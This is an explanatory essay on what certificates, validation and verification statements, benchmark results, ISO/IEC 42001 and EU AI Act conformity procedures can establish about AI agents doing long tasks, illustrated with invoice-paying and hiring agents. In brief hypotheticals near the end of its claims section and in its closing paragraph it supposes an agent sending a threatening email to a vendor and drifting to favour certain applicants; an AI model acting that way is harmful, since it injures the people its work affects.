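# What certification can and cannot establish about AI agents that work on long tasks

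## What is an AI certificate, and how is one produced?

In certification, an independent organisation checks a product, a service, a person or another organisation against written requirements and, if they are met, issues a statement saying so. Buyers and regulators use these statements for things they cannot easily examine themselves, such as medical devices or a software company's security practices. An AI certificate is such a statement about an AI system or an organisation that builds or runs one. It covers one specified system or organisation and one list of requirements, and it is no more reliable than the evidence the assessor gathered.

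Certification is one form of conformity assessment, and a laboratory test is another. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for the field, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements (SIST, 2020). The object can be a product, process, system, person or body, among other things, and a specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated. The claim is the exact statement about the object that the assessment has to support.

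### The agent and its task

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out sequences of actions with tools, with little human involvement between steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies five traits. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software such as databases and web browsers, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (for example, by sending emails, writing files or moving money), and adjusts its plan in response to results. The paper treats calling outside software as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model.

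In an invented example, a company hands its supplier invoices to an agent for a month at a time. The agent reads the accounts department's email, edits the ledger, and may pay up to 5,000 euros per invoice without approval. The monthly total has no limit, so the agent could pay out a million euros across 200 invoices. Real agents do much the same work. Nannini and colleagues describe finance agents that extract data from PDF invoices, check them against purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payment.

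The month's work is a long-horizon task, meaning a task of many dependent steps, such as one that would take a skilled person days or weeks. The dependence matters as much as the length, because processing two hundred unrelated invoices would be two hundred short tasks. In the month's work, if the agent saves the wrong bank details for a supplier on the third, it may pay the wrong account on the twentieth, and by then the ledger will contain the same error.

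The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time a person takes to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. The tests behind this measure have included few long tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) held 228 tasks, and METR expected only 31 of them to take a person eight hours or more. METR's November update added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still concludes that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

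### From object to certificate

Every assessment follows a scheme, which is a set of rules that describes the objects it applies to, identifies the requirements and sets the method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes the usual steps in a draft of ISO/IEC 17067, its guide to such schemes. The assessor selects what to examine, gathers evidence, reviews it, decides whether the requirements are met, and issues a statement. Checks continue afterwards if the object or its production can change. ISO has since moved the guide to a final draft.

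Selection covers the planning and sampling, and for the invoice agent the first difficulty is deciding what to certify. The object could be the language model, the agent built on that model with its instructions and tool connections, or the agent as installed in one company with that company's bank permissions and approval rules. Nannini and colleagues distinguish strictly between the model and the agent, and point out that different companies may supply them. A certificate for the model alone would leave out the payment permissions, which are most of what an accounts department would worry about.

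ISO allows general requirements, such as "fit for intended purpose", but recommends stating results with limiting values and tolerances where possible. "The agent handles invoices reliably" is hard for an assessor to test, whereas a test could contradict "Of the payments it makes without approval, at most one in a thousand goes to an account that the supplier did not register". ISO also describes a trade-off in how much detail the assessment method should specify. If the scheme lets each assessor choose the checks, two certificates under it can be based on quite different work. Very detailed rules make the results comparable, but the scheme then applies to fewer cases and is slower to improve. Slow improvement seems a serious drawback for a technology that changes every few months.

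The assessor then gathers evidence, a stage that ISO calls determination. In testing, the assessor measures characteristics of the object by a set procedure, for example by running the agent through several hundred prepared invoices, some of them forged, and counting the wrong payments. In an inspection, the assessor examines the object and judges whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. An inspector might check whether the 5,000-euro limit is set in the banking software, where the agent cannot exceed it, or only in the agent's written instructions. In an audit, the assessor obtains relevant information and evaluates it objectively against the requirements. An audit could cover how the supplier approves updates, or what its staff do after a wrong payment. This stage also includes validation, which checks claims about future use, and verification,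 which checks claims about past results.

Assessors of software have long wanted more than tests. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes how this worked for medical devices in *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024). Under the former EU directives, notified bodies (the assessment organisations that member states designate) expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality system for assessment. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the assessor has to look at how the manufacturer develops it and follows it up on the market. The current regulations no longer require this for software devices, but the committee knew of no maker that had switched to the routes based on examining a specimen and then checking production.

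In the review that follows, someone considers whether the sampling and methods were suitable and adequate, and what the results show about the requirements. The next step is the decision, which ISO describes as the defining activity of conformity assessment. The reviewer may make it at the same time as the review. If the decision is favourable, the body issues its statement (the technical word is attestation) as a certificate, a mark, a licence or an entry in a public list. The statement conveys assurance, but according to SIST's text, that assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee.

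In ISO's draft, a test result applies only to the items tested, while the statement of conformity can cover the entire object. The reviewer has to judge whether the sample is good enough to support that broader statement. For a batch of kettles, the reviewer can argue that a few represent the rest because one factory made them all in the same way. Copies of one version of the invoice agent run the same software, so testing more copies would add little. The sample should instead consist of situations, such as odd supplier emails, half-corrected ledgers, and a forged change of bank details in the third week. It is much harder to judge whether a few hundred prepared situations represent a month in a real accounts department, and anyone who relies on the certificate is relying on that judgement.

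Some certificates expire, and the holder has to go through the assessment again. Others stay valid through surveillance, in which the assessor repeats some or all of the checks, either at intervals or continuously through automated monitoring. ISO bases the need for surveillance on whether the certified object can change significantly, whether production or services continue, and whether a mark remains in use. It also wants schemes to state how far the provider may modify the object before it needs another assessment. *Future Conformity Assessments for AI Safety and Security* (Valero, 2024), a presentation for the testing company DEKRA, shows a cycle of certification, surveillance and recertification.

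### Who assesses, and who checks the assessors

If the supplier of the invoice agent tests its own product, the assessment is first-party, and a statement of conformity that the supplier issues on this basis is called a declaration. If the company that wants to use the agent runs the tests, the assessment is second-party, because the assessor has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the result, and only a third party can certify the agent.

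The boundary depends on control and interest. Under SIST's text, an external body that acts on behalf of the supplier and under its control still performs a first-party activity. An outside testing team that the supplier hires and directs would presumably count as first-party too, however skilled its members are. If a tool does the assessing by itself, ISO's draft attributes the activity to the people or organisations that created the tool or are responsible for its use. This is relevant when one AI model grades another's test runs.

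Accreditation is an authority's recognition that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of assessment. An accreditation body accredits the certifier, and the certifier certifies the agent or the company. Accreditation therefore gives a buyer some reason to trust the certifier's work, but the accreditor does not test the agent. JTC 21 describes the arrangement in five levels. From lowest to highest, they are the rules for accreditation bodies (ISO/IEC 17011), the type of activity, the general standard for the assessor, any extra rules for a particular field, and the requirements for the object being assessed. The international bureau of weights and measures, BIPM, reports in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* that the body of that name became the single international authority on accreditation on 1 January 2026, replacing two older associations.

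### What the certificate can be about

Two certificates on the same supplier's website may concern quite different objects, and each type of object has its own standard for the assessors.

| Object | In the invoice example | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Product, process or service | The agent, or invoice handling as a service | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management system | The supplier's procedures for building, updating and monitoring its agents | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
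| Person | An accountant who supervises the agent | ISO/IEC 17024 |
| Claim | A statement such as "the agent made no unauthorised payment in March" | ISO/IEC 17029 |

Testing laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, and inspection bodies to ISO/IEC 17020. A certifier can draw on both, since one scheme may combine laboratory tests, inspections and audits in a single decision. Several of these standards are changing. The current standard for product certifiers is still ISO (2012), but a draft of its successor, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), was open for public comment from August to October 2026. New editions of the standards for inspection bodies and for certifiers of persons came out in the spring. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* reports that the standard for certifiers of persons now includes requirements on the use of AI in the certification process.

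For a buyer of the invoice agent, the difference between the first two rows of the table matters most. A management system certificate covers how the supplier works. A supplier can have orderly procedures for releasing updates and recording incidents and still sell an agent that accepts a forged invoice, though good procedures should make that less likely and help the supplier notice it. Valero thought in 2024 that standards already covered processes widely, and that assessing the AI system itself was more complex because it has many aspects, differs by sector and involves technology that changes quickly. The person row doesn't apply to the agent, even though it does a clerk's work, because ISO/IEC 17024 is for certifying the competence of individual human beings.

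Agents are hard to fit into a scheme that examines a fixed product at one time. According to SIST's text, the vocabulary of conformity assessment began with product certification for traditional manufactured goods. A kettle, for example, stays much the same from one day to the next. The invoice agent's behaviour depends on what suppliers write to it, what the ledger contains and its own earlier edits, so an assessor who examines it on one day sees only one of very many states. The supplier may replace the underlying model, and the company may connect a new tool or raise the payment limit, without anything that looks like a new product. A realistic test of a month's work is also long and expensive to repeat. Nannini and colleagues summarise legal scholarship that finds a similar mismatch in the EU AI Act, which assumes discrete artefacts, static risk profiles and fixed roles for the parties.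 Systems that adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools strain those assumptions. Conformity assessment can still cover agents, since it already allows for services, surveillance and continuous monitoring, but the assessor has to judge how the agent will handle next month's invoices using evidence from before the month began.

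## Which claims may an assessment support?

A supplier that wants a statement about next month's invoices is asking someone to confirm a prediction. ISO/IEC 17029, the international standard for this kind of work, covers bodies that check claims about the future or the past. ISO (2019) published it and kept it in force after a review in 2025. The full English text is public in BBSQ's *Conformity assessment* (2022), an identical draft standard from the Bahamian standards bureau. Its introduction lists greenhouse gas emissions and environmental product declarations as current uses, and artificial intelligence among the possible new ones.

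### Claims about the future and the past

Under ISO/IEC 17029, a claim is information that the client declares, and the assessor evaluates that claim, not the product behind it. European Accreditation's *Question 41.8 ISO/IEC 17029 Validation and Verification* (2021) reads the standard the same way in answering a question about schemes for checking CVs and the ethics of trade. The claim may concern a single moment or a period, and it should be clear enough for an assessor to evaluate consistently. The client is responsible for the claim, and the assessor for having sufficient and appropriate evidence. The assessor may not confirm a claim that it helped the client to establish.

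Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The assessor examines whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind the claim are reasonable. The evidence can come from real or simulated sources. Verification uses historical data to confirm that a claim about past events or results is true. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the text of ISO/IEC 17000, uses the terms "plausibility" for validation and "truthfulness" for verification.

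Suppose the invoice supplier claims that its agent will not pay any unregistered account in April. A validator would ask why the supplier expects April's invoices to resemble the ones it tested, and whether the banking software blocks unregistered accounts. If the supplier instead claims that the agent did not pay any unregistered account in March, a verifier can compare the March bank statements with the register. The validator judges only whether the April claim is plausible, so the claim could turn out false even if the validator made no mistake.

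The two standards are not fully consistent. In ISO's vocabulary, certification is any third-party statement of conformity about an object other than an assessment body, and a claim can be such an object, so a third party's validation statement would seem to be a certification. ISO/IEC 17029 treats them as different because a certificate attests conformity for a defined period, whereas a validation or verification statement reflects only the situation on the day of issue. ISO's *Conformity assessment* guidelines for validation and verification programmes add that such statements normally have no period of validity, and that any repeat is a new assessment rather than surveillance. If new facts emerge that could materially affect the statement, the assessor has to tell the client and consider revising or withdrawing it. But no routine check would reveal that the supplier had replaced the agent's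 model a week after the statement was issued.

A scheme can also set a level of assurance, which is the degree of confidence in the claim. The standard's examples are absolute, reasonable and limited assurance, and the level determines how thoroughly the assessor checks the claim. For the March claim, limited assurance might mean checking a sample of payments, and reasonable assurance might mean tracing most of them to the bank's records. The standard attaches no numbers to these levels, so two schemes could require quite different amounts of work for "reasonable assurance". The assessor also considers whether an error is material, meaning significant to the people who will use the claim. A 4,900-euro payment to a stranger is material, while a two-cent rounding error probably isn't.

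The final statement must show a reader what the assessor confirmed. It identifies the client, the assessor, and the claim with its date or period. It also shows whether the assessor carried out a validation or a verification, and whether as a first, second or third party. It gives the scope, the scheme and requirements, the decision with any level of assurance, and the date of issue. For AI agents, the description of the supporting data as hypothetical, projected or historical may be the most useful item. Invoices that a test team forged would presumably be hypothetical, while the March bank records are historical. A supplier may advertise the statement only in relation to the confirmed claim, and may not suggest that an assessor has certified the product.

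### Other meanings of "validation"

Engineers and AI developers use "validation" for several other activities, and any of them might appear in a supplier's sales material.

| Field | What people do when they "validate" | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Confirm that a claim about future use is plausible | An assessor examines the claim about April's payments |
| Software engineering | Check that a product meets the needs of its intended use | The accounts department tries the agent on its own work |
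| Machine learning | Compare versions of a model on data kept out of its training | The supplier picks the version that reads invoices best |
| Laboratory testing | Show that a test method suits its purpose | The laboratory checks that its scoring catches wrong payments |

NIST's *Outline* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's plan for an AI testing standard, uses the engineering definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000. Verification compares a system with its specifications, and validation compares it with what the user needs. For example, an agent could meet every written specification and still be useless to a company whose suppliers send handwritten invoices.

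The machine-learning meaning of "validated" is the most likely to mislead a buyer. Developers set aside part of their data, called the validation set, and use it to choose between versions and settings. They then measure the chosen version on separate test data. Because they picked the version that did best on the validation set, its score on that set tends to overstate how well it performs. "Validated on 10,000 invoices" may describe only this step in the product's development, without any outside confirmation.

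NIST acknowledges that people use some of these terms inconsistently even within AI, and its own documents show how easily this happens. Its report AI 800-4 (2026) describes monitoring after deployment as necessary to "validate" that a system is operating reliably in the real world. A conformity assessor would use "verification" for checking the logs of past operation. In August 2026, NIST was still seeking comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announces a draft method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives.

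### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Buyers of AI products may also see certificates to ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks and the possible effects of its systems on people and society. It must also choose controls, justify any it leaves out, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An auditor at the invoice supplier might pick a few recent releases and ask who approved them and on what evidence, or follow one complaint about a misdirected payment to see whether anyone dealt with the cause.

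The standard sets no error rate for the organisation's products. Under one of its controls, the organisation defines how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria. One supplier might release an agent that misdirects one payment in a hundred, while another might allow no more than one in ten thousand. Both could obtain the certificate if they can justify their criteria in light of their risk assessments and show that they follow them. A buyer therefore cannot infer from the certificate how often the agent goes wrong.

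A management system certificate has some value as indirect evidence. If the buyer asks for the supplier's release criterion and latest test results, the certificate gives some reason to believe that the supplier applies the criterion. The buyer also needs to read the certificate's scope, because an organisation can have its management system certified for only some of its activities.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, governs the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors need to know, to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. This should make audits more competent and easier to compare, but they are still audits of an organisation. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certified organisation may not put the certifier's mark on a product or use it in any way that could suggest the product conforms.

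### Claims from benchmark results

Assessors mostly depend on tests for direct evidence about behaviour, and many tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that the guide covers language models and agent systems, and that such benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. The draft's practices include reporting qualified claims, and according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, it also advises evaluators not to generalise beyond a benchmark's scope. The guidance is voluntary, so it binds an assessor only if a scheme adopts it.

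AI 800-3, which NIST published in February, is more specific about what qualification involves. As NIST's *New Report* explains, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without making clear whether it is benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the questions in the benchmark, or generalised accuracy, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions.

The uncertainty differs between the two. Suppose a laboratory gives the invoice agent *n* prepared cases and runs each one *k* times. Let *B* be the variance in the agent's success rate from case to case, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same case. If the cases are a random draw from a large population, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is roughly

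*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*).

Only the second term applies to benchmark accuracy, because the cases are fixed. With enough repeat runs, the laboratory can determine almost exactly how the agent performs on these 400 cases. Repeat runs do not change the *B*/*n* term, so a claim about invoices like these needs more cases.

NIST applied its statistical methods to 22 language models on three benchmarks. For some pairs of models, the difference in benchmark accuracy was statistically significant but the difference in generalised accuracy was not. For such a pair, an evaluator could correctly report that one model did better on the test, but would not have good evidence that it is better at that kind of question in general.

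The same average can also come from different patterns of failure. The tested models scored roughly 83% both on reading small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid, but their results on any one question were more consistent from run to run on the table task. For the invoice agent, this consistency could matter more than the average. If the agent always fails on credit notes, the company can send those to a clerk, but if it fails on different invoices each time, there is no obvious group to send.

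Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to include this kind of reliability in the guidance. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. They want evaluators to stop presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability. They also want claims to reflect whether a person will check the agent's work, since 90% accuracy might be enough for an assistant but far too low for an agent that works alone. This seems right for payments, where the cost of an error depends heavily on whether anyone sees it before the money is sent.

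Generalised accuracy still concerns only questions similar to those in the benchmark. External validity concerns whether success carries over to other settings. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system that solves olympiad problems accurately. Claiming that the system will also solve textbook linear algebra problems in a different format requires further evidence. The same applies to claiming that an agent tested on prepared invoices will succeed in an accounts department, which differs from the test in many more ways.

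There is little official guidance on how to interpret evaluation results. The best-practice document that the international evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) issued in July does not cover this. It also excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about reliability, the software around the model and the configuration of the test environment, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

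### Four claims about the invoice agent

*Reality Check* (2025) argues that evaluators can support broader claims about AI when their methods cover more of the context in which it is used. The invoice agent's supplier might want to make any of four claims, and each stronger claim needs evidence beyond what the weaker ones need.

The claim "the company follows a process" is the easiest to support. An auditor can collect the evidence, which consists of procedures, release records, interviews and a sample of past decisions, without running the agent. A certifier that works to ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 can issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the management system as a whole. If the buyer cares only about a narrower fact, such as whether the supplier approved every release between January and June, a verification body could confirm that instead. A single unapproved release would refute this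 narrower claim, but it could still be true after a hundred misdirected payments. Those payments ought to make an auditor question the purpose of the approvals.

The claim "It passed these tests" is about the agent itself. A more usable form would be "On 3 June, version 4.2 of the agent, with its bank connection and a 5,000-euro limit in place, handled 392 of 400 prepared cases correctly, against a pass mark of 390." To support this claim, the assessor needs the exact version, instructions and tools, the scoring rule, and the records of every run. If the supplier ran the whole set ten times and reported only the best result, 392 would be accurate but badly misleading. The pass mark should also be set before the test.

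A testing laboratory working to ISO/IEC 17025 can report this result. A product certifier working to ISO/IEC 17065 can also make the pass mark a requirement for a certificate. A verification body is the wrong choice, even though verification concerns past results, because ISO/IEC 17029 excludes the results of testing, inspection and certification from the claims it covers. A verifier may use a test report as evidence for another claim, but then takes responsibility for accepting the report.

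The claim about 3 June will stay true no matter how the agent behaves in September. NIST's outline describes evaluation results as generally time-bound, and presents this as a particular problem for AI because both the systems and their surroundings change.

A claim that the agent meets a specific error rate under specific conditions is closer to what an accounts department wants to know. The supplier might claim that at most one in a thousand payments the agent makes without approval goes to an unregistered account. The conditions might be that the company uses version 4.2, invoices are in English or German, the bank enforces the payment limit, and an accountant reviews every change of bank details. The assessor needs test cases that represent those conditions, repeated runs, a stated level of statistical confidence, and evidence that the conditions hold in the buyer's office. The number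 of test cases required can be very large.

An error rate per payment and an error rate per month are separate claims. If an agent misdirects one payment in a thousand and its errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of misdirecting at least one in a month of 200 payments (1 − 0.999^200). In long tasks, errors will often not be independent, because an early mistake can carry over into later payments. An assessor who tested only single invoices therefore has little basis for a monthly claim.

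Who can issue the statement depends on the period it covers. A verification body can check March's payments against bank records and count the errors, and the company's monitoring would supply much of the data. A validation body can confirm only that the rate claimed for next month is plausible. A product certifier could certify that the agent meets the rate under the listed conditions and keep checking through surveillance. Product certification looks like the better fit for a buyer who intends to use the agent for a year, provided the certifier's evidence covers a month's work and not just individual invoices.

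The claim "It is safe" does not specify which harms count, who might suffer them, how often they may occur, or under what conditions, and an assessor would need to know all of these. ISO/IEC 17029 requires a validation body to check, before accepting the work, that it understands the claim and that the requirements are suitable, so a careful body would send this claim back. According to NIST's outline, evaluators cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria, and cannot establish some characteristics of systems built on large language models with complete certainty. For benchmarks that measure harmful output, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) recommends making safety claims only about specific properties that there is evidence the test measures.

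An inspection body could formally assess an invoice agent against the requirement "safe for use in an accounts department", because ISO's vocabulary lets inspectors use professional judgement to assess general requirements. But inspectors have far less experience with invoice agents than with products such as kettles. Certifiers have long confirmed that kettles are safe, and by "safe" they mean that a kettle has passed a test for each hazard on a known list, such as electric shock and overheating. An agent that can write emails and edit files can cause harm in ways that nobody has listed.

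The supplier could make its own list of failures, such as misdirected payments, leaked bank details and deleted ledger entries, set a limit for each, and ask an assessor to examine them under stated conditions. That would replace "it is safe" with several claims about error rates, each needing its own evidence. Those claims would not cover failures missing from the list, such as the agent sending a threatening email to a vendor over a disputed bill.

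## What does conformity with the EU AI Act attest?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show that the system meets a list of legal requirements when used for its intended purpose. This is a narrower claim than that the system is safe. The provider then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, no independent body checks the claim before sale, so in ISO's vocabulary the result is a supplier's declaration rather than a certification.

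### Which systems need an assessment

The Act classifies systems by use rather than technology, and the invoice agent probably falls outside the high-risk class. The survey of agent types by Nannini and colleagues counts a finance agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, but not merely because it reads invoices and triggers payments. An agent that can pay out a million euros a month may therefore need no conformity assessment under the Act, in which case its supplier would have no AI Act marking to show customers.

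Different rules apply to hiring. Suppose the supplier also sells an agent that runs hiring rounds. Over six weeks it reads 900 applications, ranks the applicants, writes to those it rejects, books interviews for the others, and revises its ranking as the interview notes come in. Employment is one of the eight areas in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes screening applicants as an example. A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption might cover an agent that only finds free meeting rooms.

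| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider (Annex VI) |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body (Annex VII) |
| High-risk AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and some other products | Whoever the product law requires |
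| Systems below the high-risk class | Nobody |

The supplier therefore does its own assessment of the hiring agent. It could also pay a certifier for a voluntary certificate, but that would not be part of the Act's procedure. According to the Act's recitals, lawmakers limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience was in product safety and the risks here are different in kind. The European Commission can later require assessment by a notified body for the other Annex III uses.

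AI inside a regulated product follows the conformity assessment procedure in that product's own law. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) maps these procedures product by product and finds gaps. An AI component counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires a third-party assessment, and most of those laws were not written with AI in mind. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from third-party assessment, so custom-made diagnostic software can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements even where a wrong output could contribute to a patient's death.

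Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it applies harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act on 8 July, confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI to such a product, provided it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amendment removes machinery from this group, and the Commission is to add AI requirements to the separate machinery regulation.

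### How the claim depends on the intended purpose

The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider sets it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the hiring agent's manual limits the agent to office jobs in Germany but a brochure offers it "for every vacancy", the brochure counts too.

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system, and Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system. European standards bodies are writing standards for most of these requirements, and drafts have the prefix "prEN".

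| Article | What the provider needs | European standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management process that continues through the system's life | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Suitable training and test data, checked for bias | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 |
| 11 | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | No separate standard; Annex IV lists the contents |
| 12 | Automatic logs | prEN 18229-1, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 |
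| 13 | Instructions that let a customer interpret and use the output properly | prEN 18229-1 |
| 14 | Ways for people to monitor the system, intervene and stop it | prEN 18229-1 |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18229-2, prEN 18282 |
| 17 | A quality management system | EN 18286 |

Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". The Act does not supply them. The hiring agent's supplier might compare the agent with a panel of recruiters and require 95% confidence that it rejects at most 3% of the applicants the panel considers qualified. A competitor might allow 10%. Both could declare conformity if they can defend their figures as appropriate, and both products would carry the same marking.

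A buyer who wants to tell the two apart has to read the instructions. Article 15 requires that accuracy levels and metrics "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the level of accuracy for which the provider has tested the system and "which can be expected", along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. (The same article also speaks of accuracy the provider has "validated", in the engineering sense and not the sense of ISO/IEC 17029.)

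The tested accuracy describes past performance, while the expected accuracy is a prediction that holds only for the stated purpose and circumstances. If a customer uses the agent to select nurses in Portugal, they can infer little from the figure for German office jobs. A customer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties.

The Act does not prescribe the unit of measurement, so the supplier could count errors per application and never test a complete hiring round. But if the intended purpose is to run the whole round, a per-application metric is hard to defend as appropriate, and an authority that later examined the file would have grounds to object. A harmonised standard could settle this by requiring tests of the whole task.

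### From the assessment to the CE marking

Under Annex VI, the internal control procedure, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation. For the hiring agent, the same company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and approves its own documentation.

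The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system complies with the Act and that the provider alone is responsible for the declaration. The provider also affixes the CE marking, in digital form if the product is purely digital, and registers most Annex III systems in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years and show it on request to market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. For a provider that assesses its own system, the main outside pressure is the possibility of a later inspection by these authorities.

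In the Annex VII procedure, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. If both comply, it approves the quality management system and issues a certificate for the technical documentation. The provider normally runs the tests. The notified body can ask for more tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can access the training and test data where its task requires this, but it can access the trained model only if it has exhausted other reasonable means and they were not enough.

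After approval, the notified body audits the quality system periodically and may test the AI system again. Jacobs and colleagues regard this surveillance as essential because a one-off inspection is inconclusive when a system keeps learning or nobody can inspect its workings. They argue that the assessor also needs to see how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour over time. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality system once, and no outsider later checks whether the provider still follows it. The hiring agent seems to need this follow-up at least as much as a face-recognition gate does, since its behaviour depends on six weeks of accumulated notes and messages.

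For AI in products, the original Act let some assessments leave out the quality system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that under the Commission's proposed correction, an assessor could in some cases examine only the organisation and never the AI system. The final text of the European Union's July amendment requires an assessment of the quality system but avoids this problem by keeping Annex VII's provisions on technical documentation and further tests.

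The marking gives the provider limited legal protection. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it does not shield a provider from product liability, and passing a procedure often does not justify concluding that the system meets every mandatory safety requirement. Non-compliance with the Act has more legal weight, since Nannini and colleagues expect courts to treat it as strong evidence that a product is defective.

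### The dates and standards after July 2026

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Other parts of the Act, including its prohibitions, already apply.

Systems put on the market before the relevant date get a further concession. If the supplier lawfully puts its hiring agent on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this concession ends on 2 August 2030. Few suppliers of agents are likely to leave a design unchanged for long, though which updates count as significant is debatable.

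No notified body had a designation under the AI Act in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. The amendment therefore lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. An authority must already have checked that these bodies meet certain conditions, including independence from the provider and enough competent staff. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The requirements for AI in products start to apply only about six months after that, so the arrangement seems most useful to manufacturers that want an early assessment.

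Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. The first AI Act standard to be cited appears to be EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The citation helps a provider show conformity with Article 17, but it creates no presumption about the hiring agent's accuracy or the quality of its logs.

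The drafts on risk management, oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias were further behind. In early 2026 they had not entered public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, and the risk management draft alone had more than 400 requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible, aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote. Until the Official Journal cites standards for Articles 9 to 15, or the Commission adopts common specifications, a biometric provider cannot choose self-assessment. The supplier of the hiring agent assesses itself either way, but without the standards it has to argue its compliance from the Act's general wording.

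The drafting process has critics too. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took the matter up with the Commission in November. The committees' work matters because their standards will turn words such as "appropriate" into something an assessor can check.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot fill the gap. Nannini and colleagues point out that it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act and concerns a different kind of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas EN 18286 deals with risks to people outside the organisation, such as the rejected applicants.

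### How the Act applies to agents

The 2024 Act does not use the term "AI agent", but an agent easily meets its definition of an AI system. The language model inside the agent usually falls under separate duties for general-purpose AI models. The model's provider must document it, respect EU copyright law in training and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

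None of this leads to a CE marking. Model providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, but according to the July amendment, such codes grant no presumption of conformity. The supplier of the hiring agent can use the model provider's documentation in its own risk assessment, but must still assess the agent with its instructions, tools and permissions.

Nannini and colleagues argue that some high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act. Their concern is behavioural drift, a change in how an agent acts after deployment, for example because its memory builds up across sessions or it finds new ways to combine its tools. Even if nobody changed its software, the hiring agent might gradually come to favour applicants from one former employer because the first few it recommended did well in interviews.

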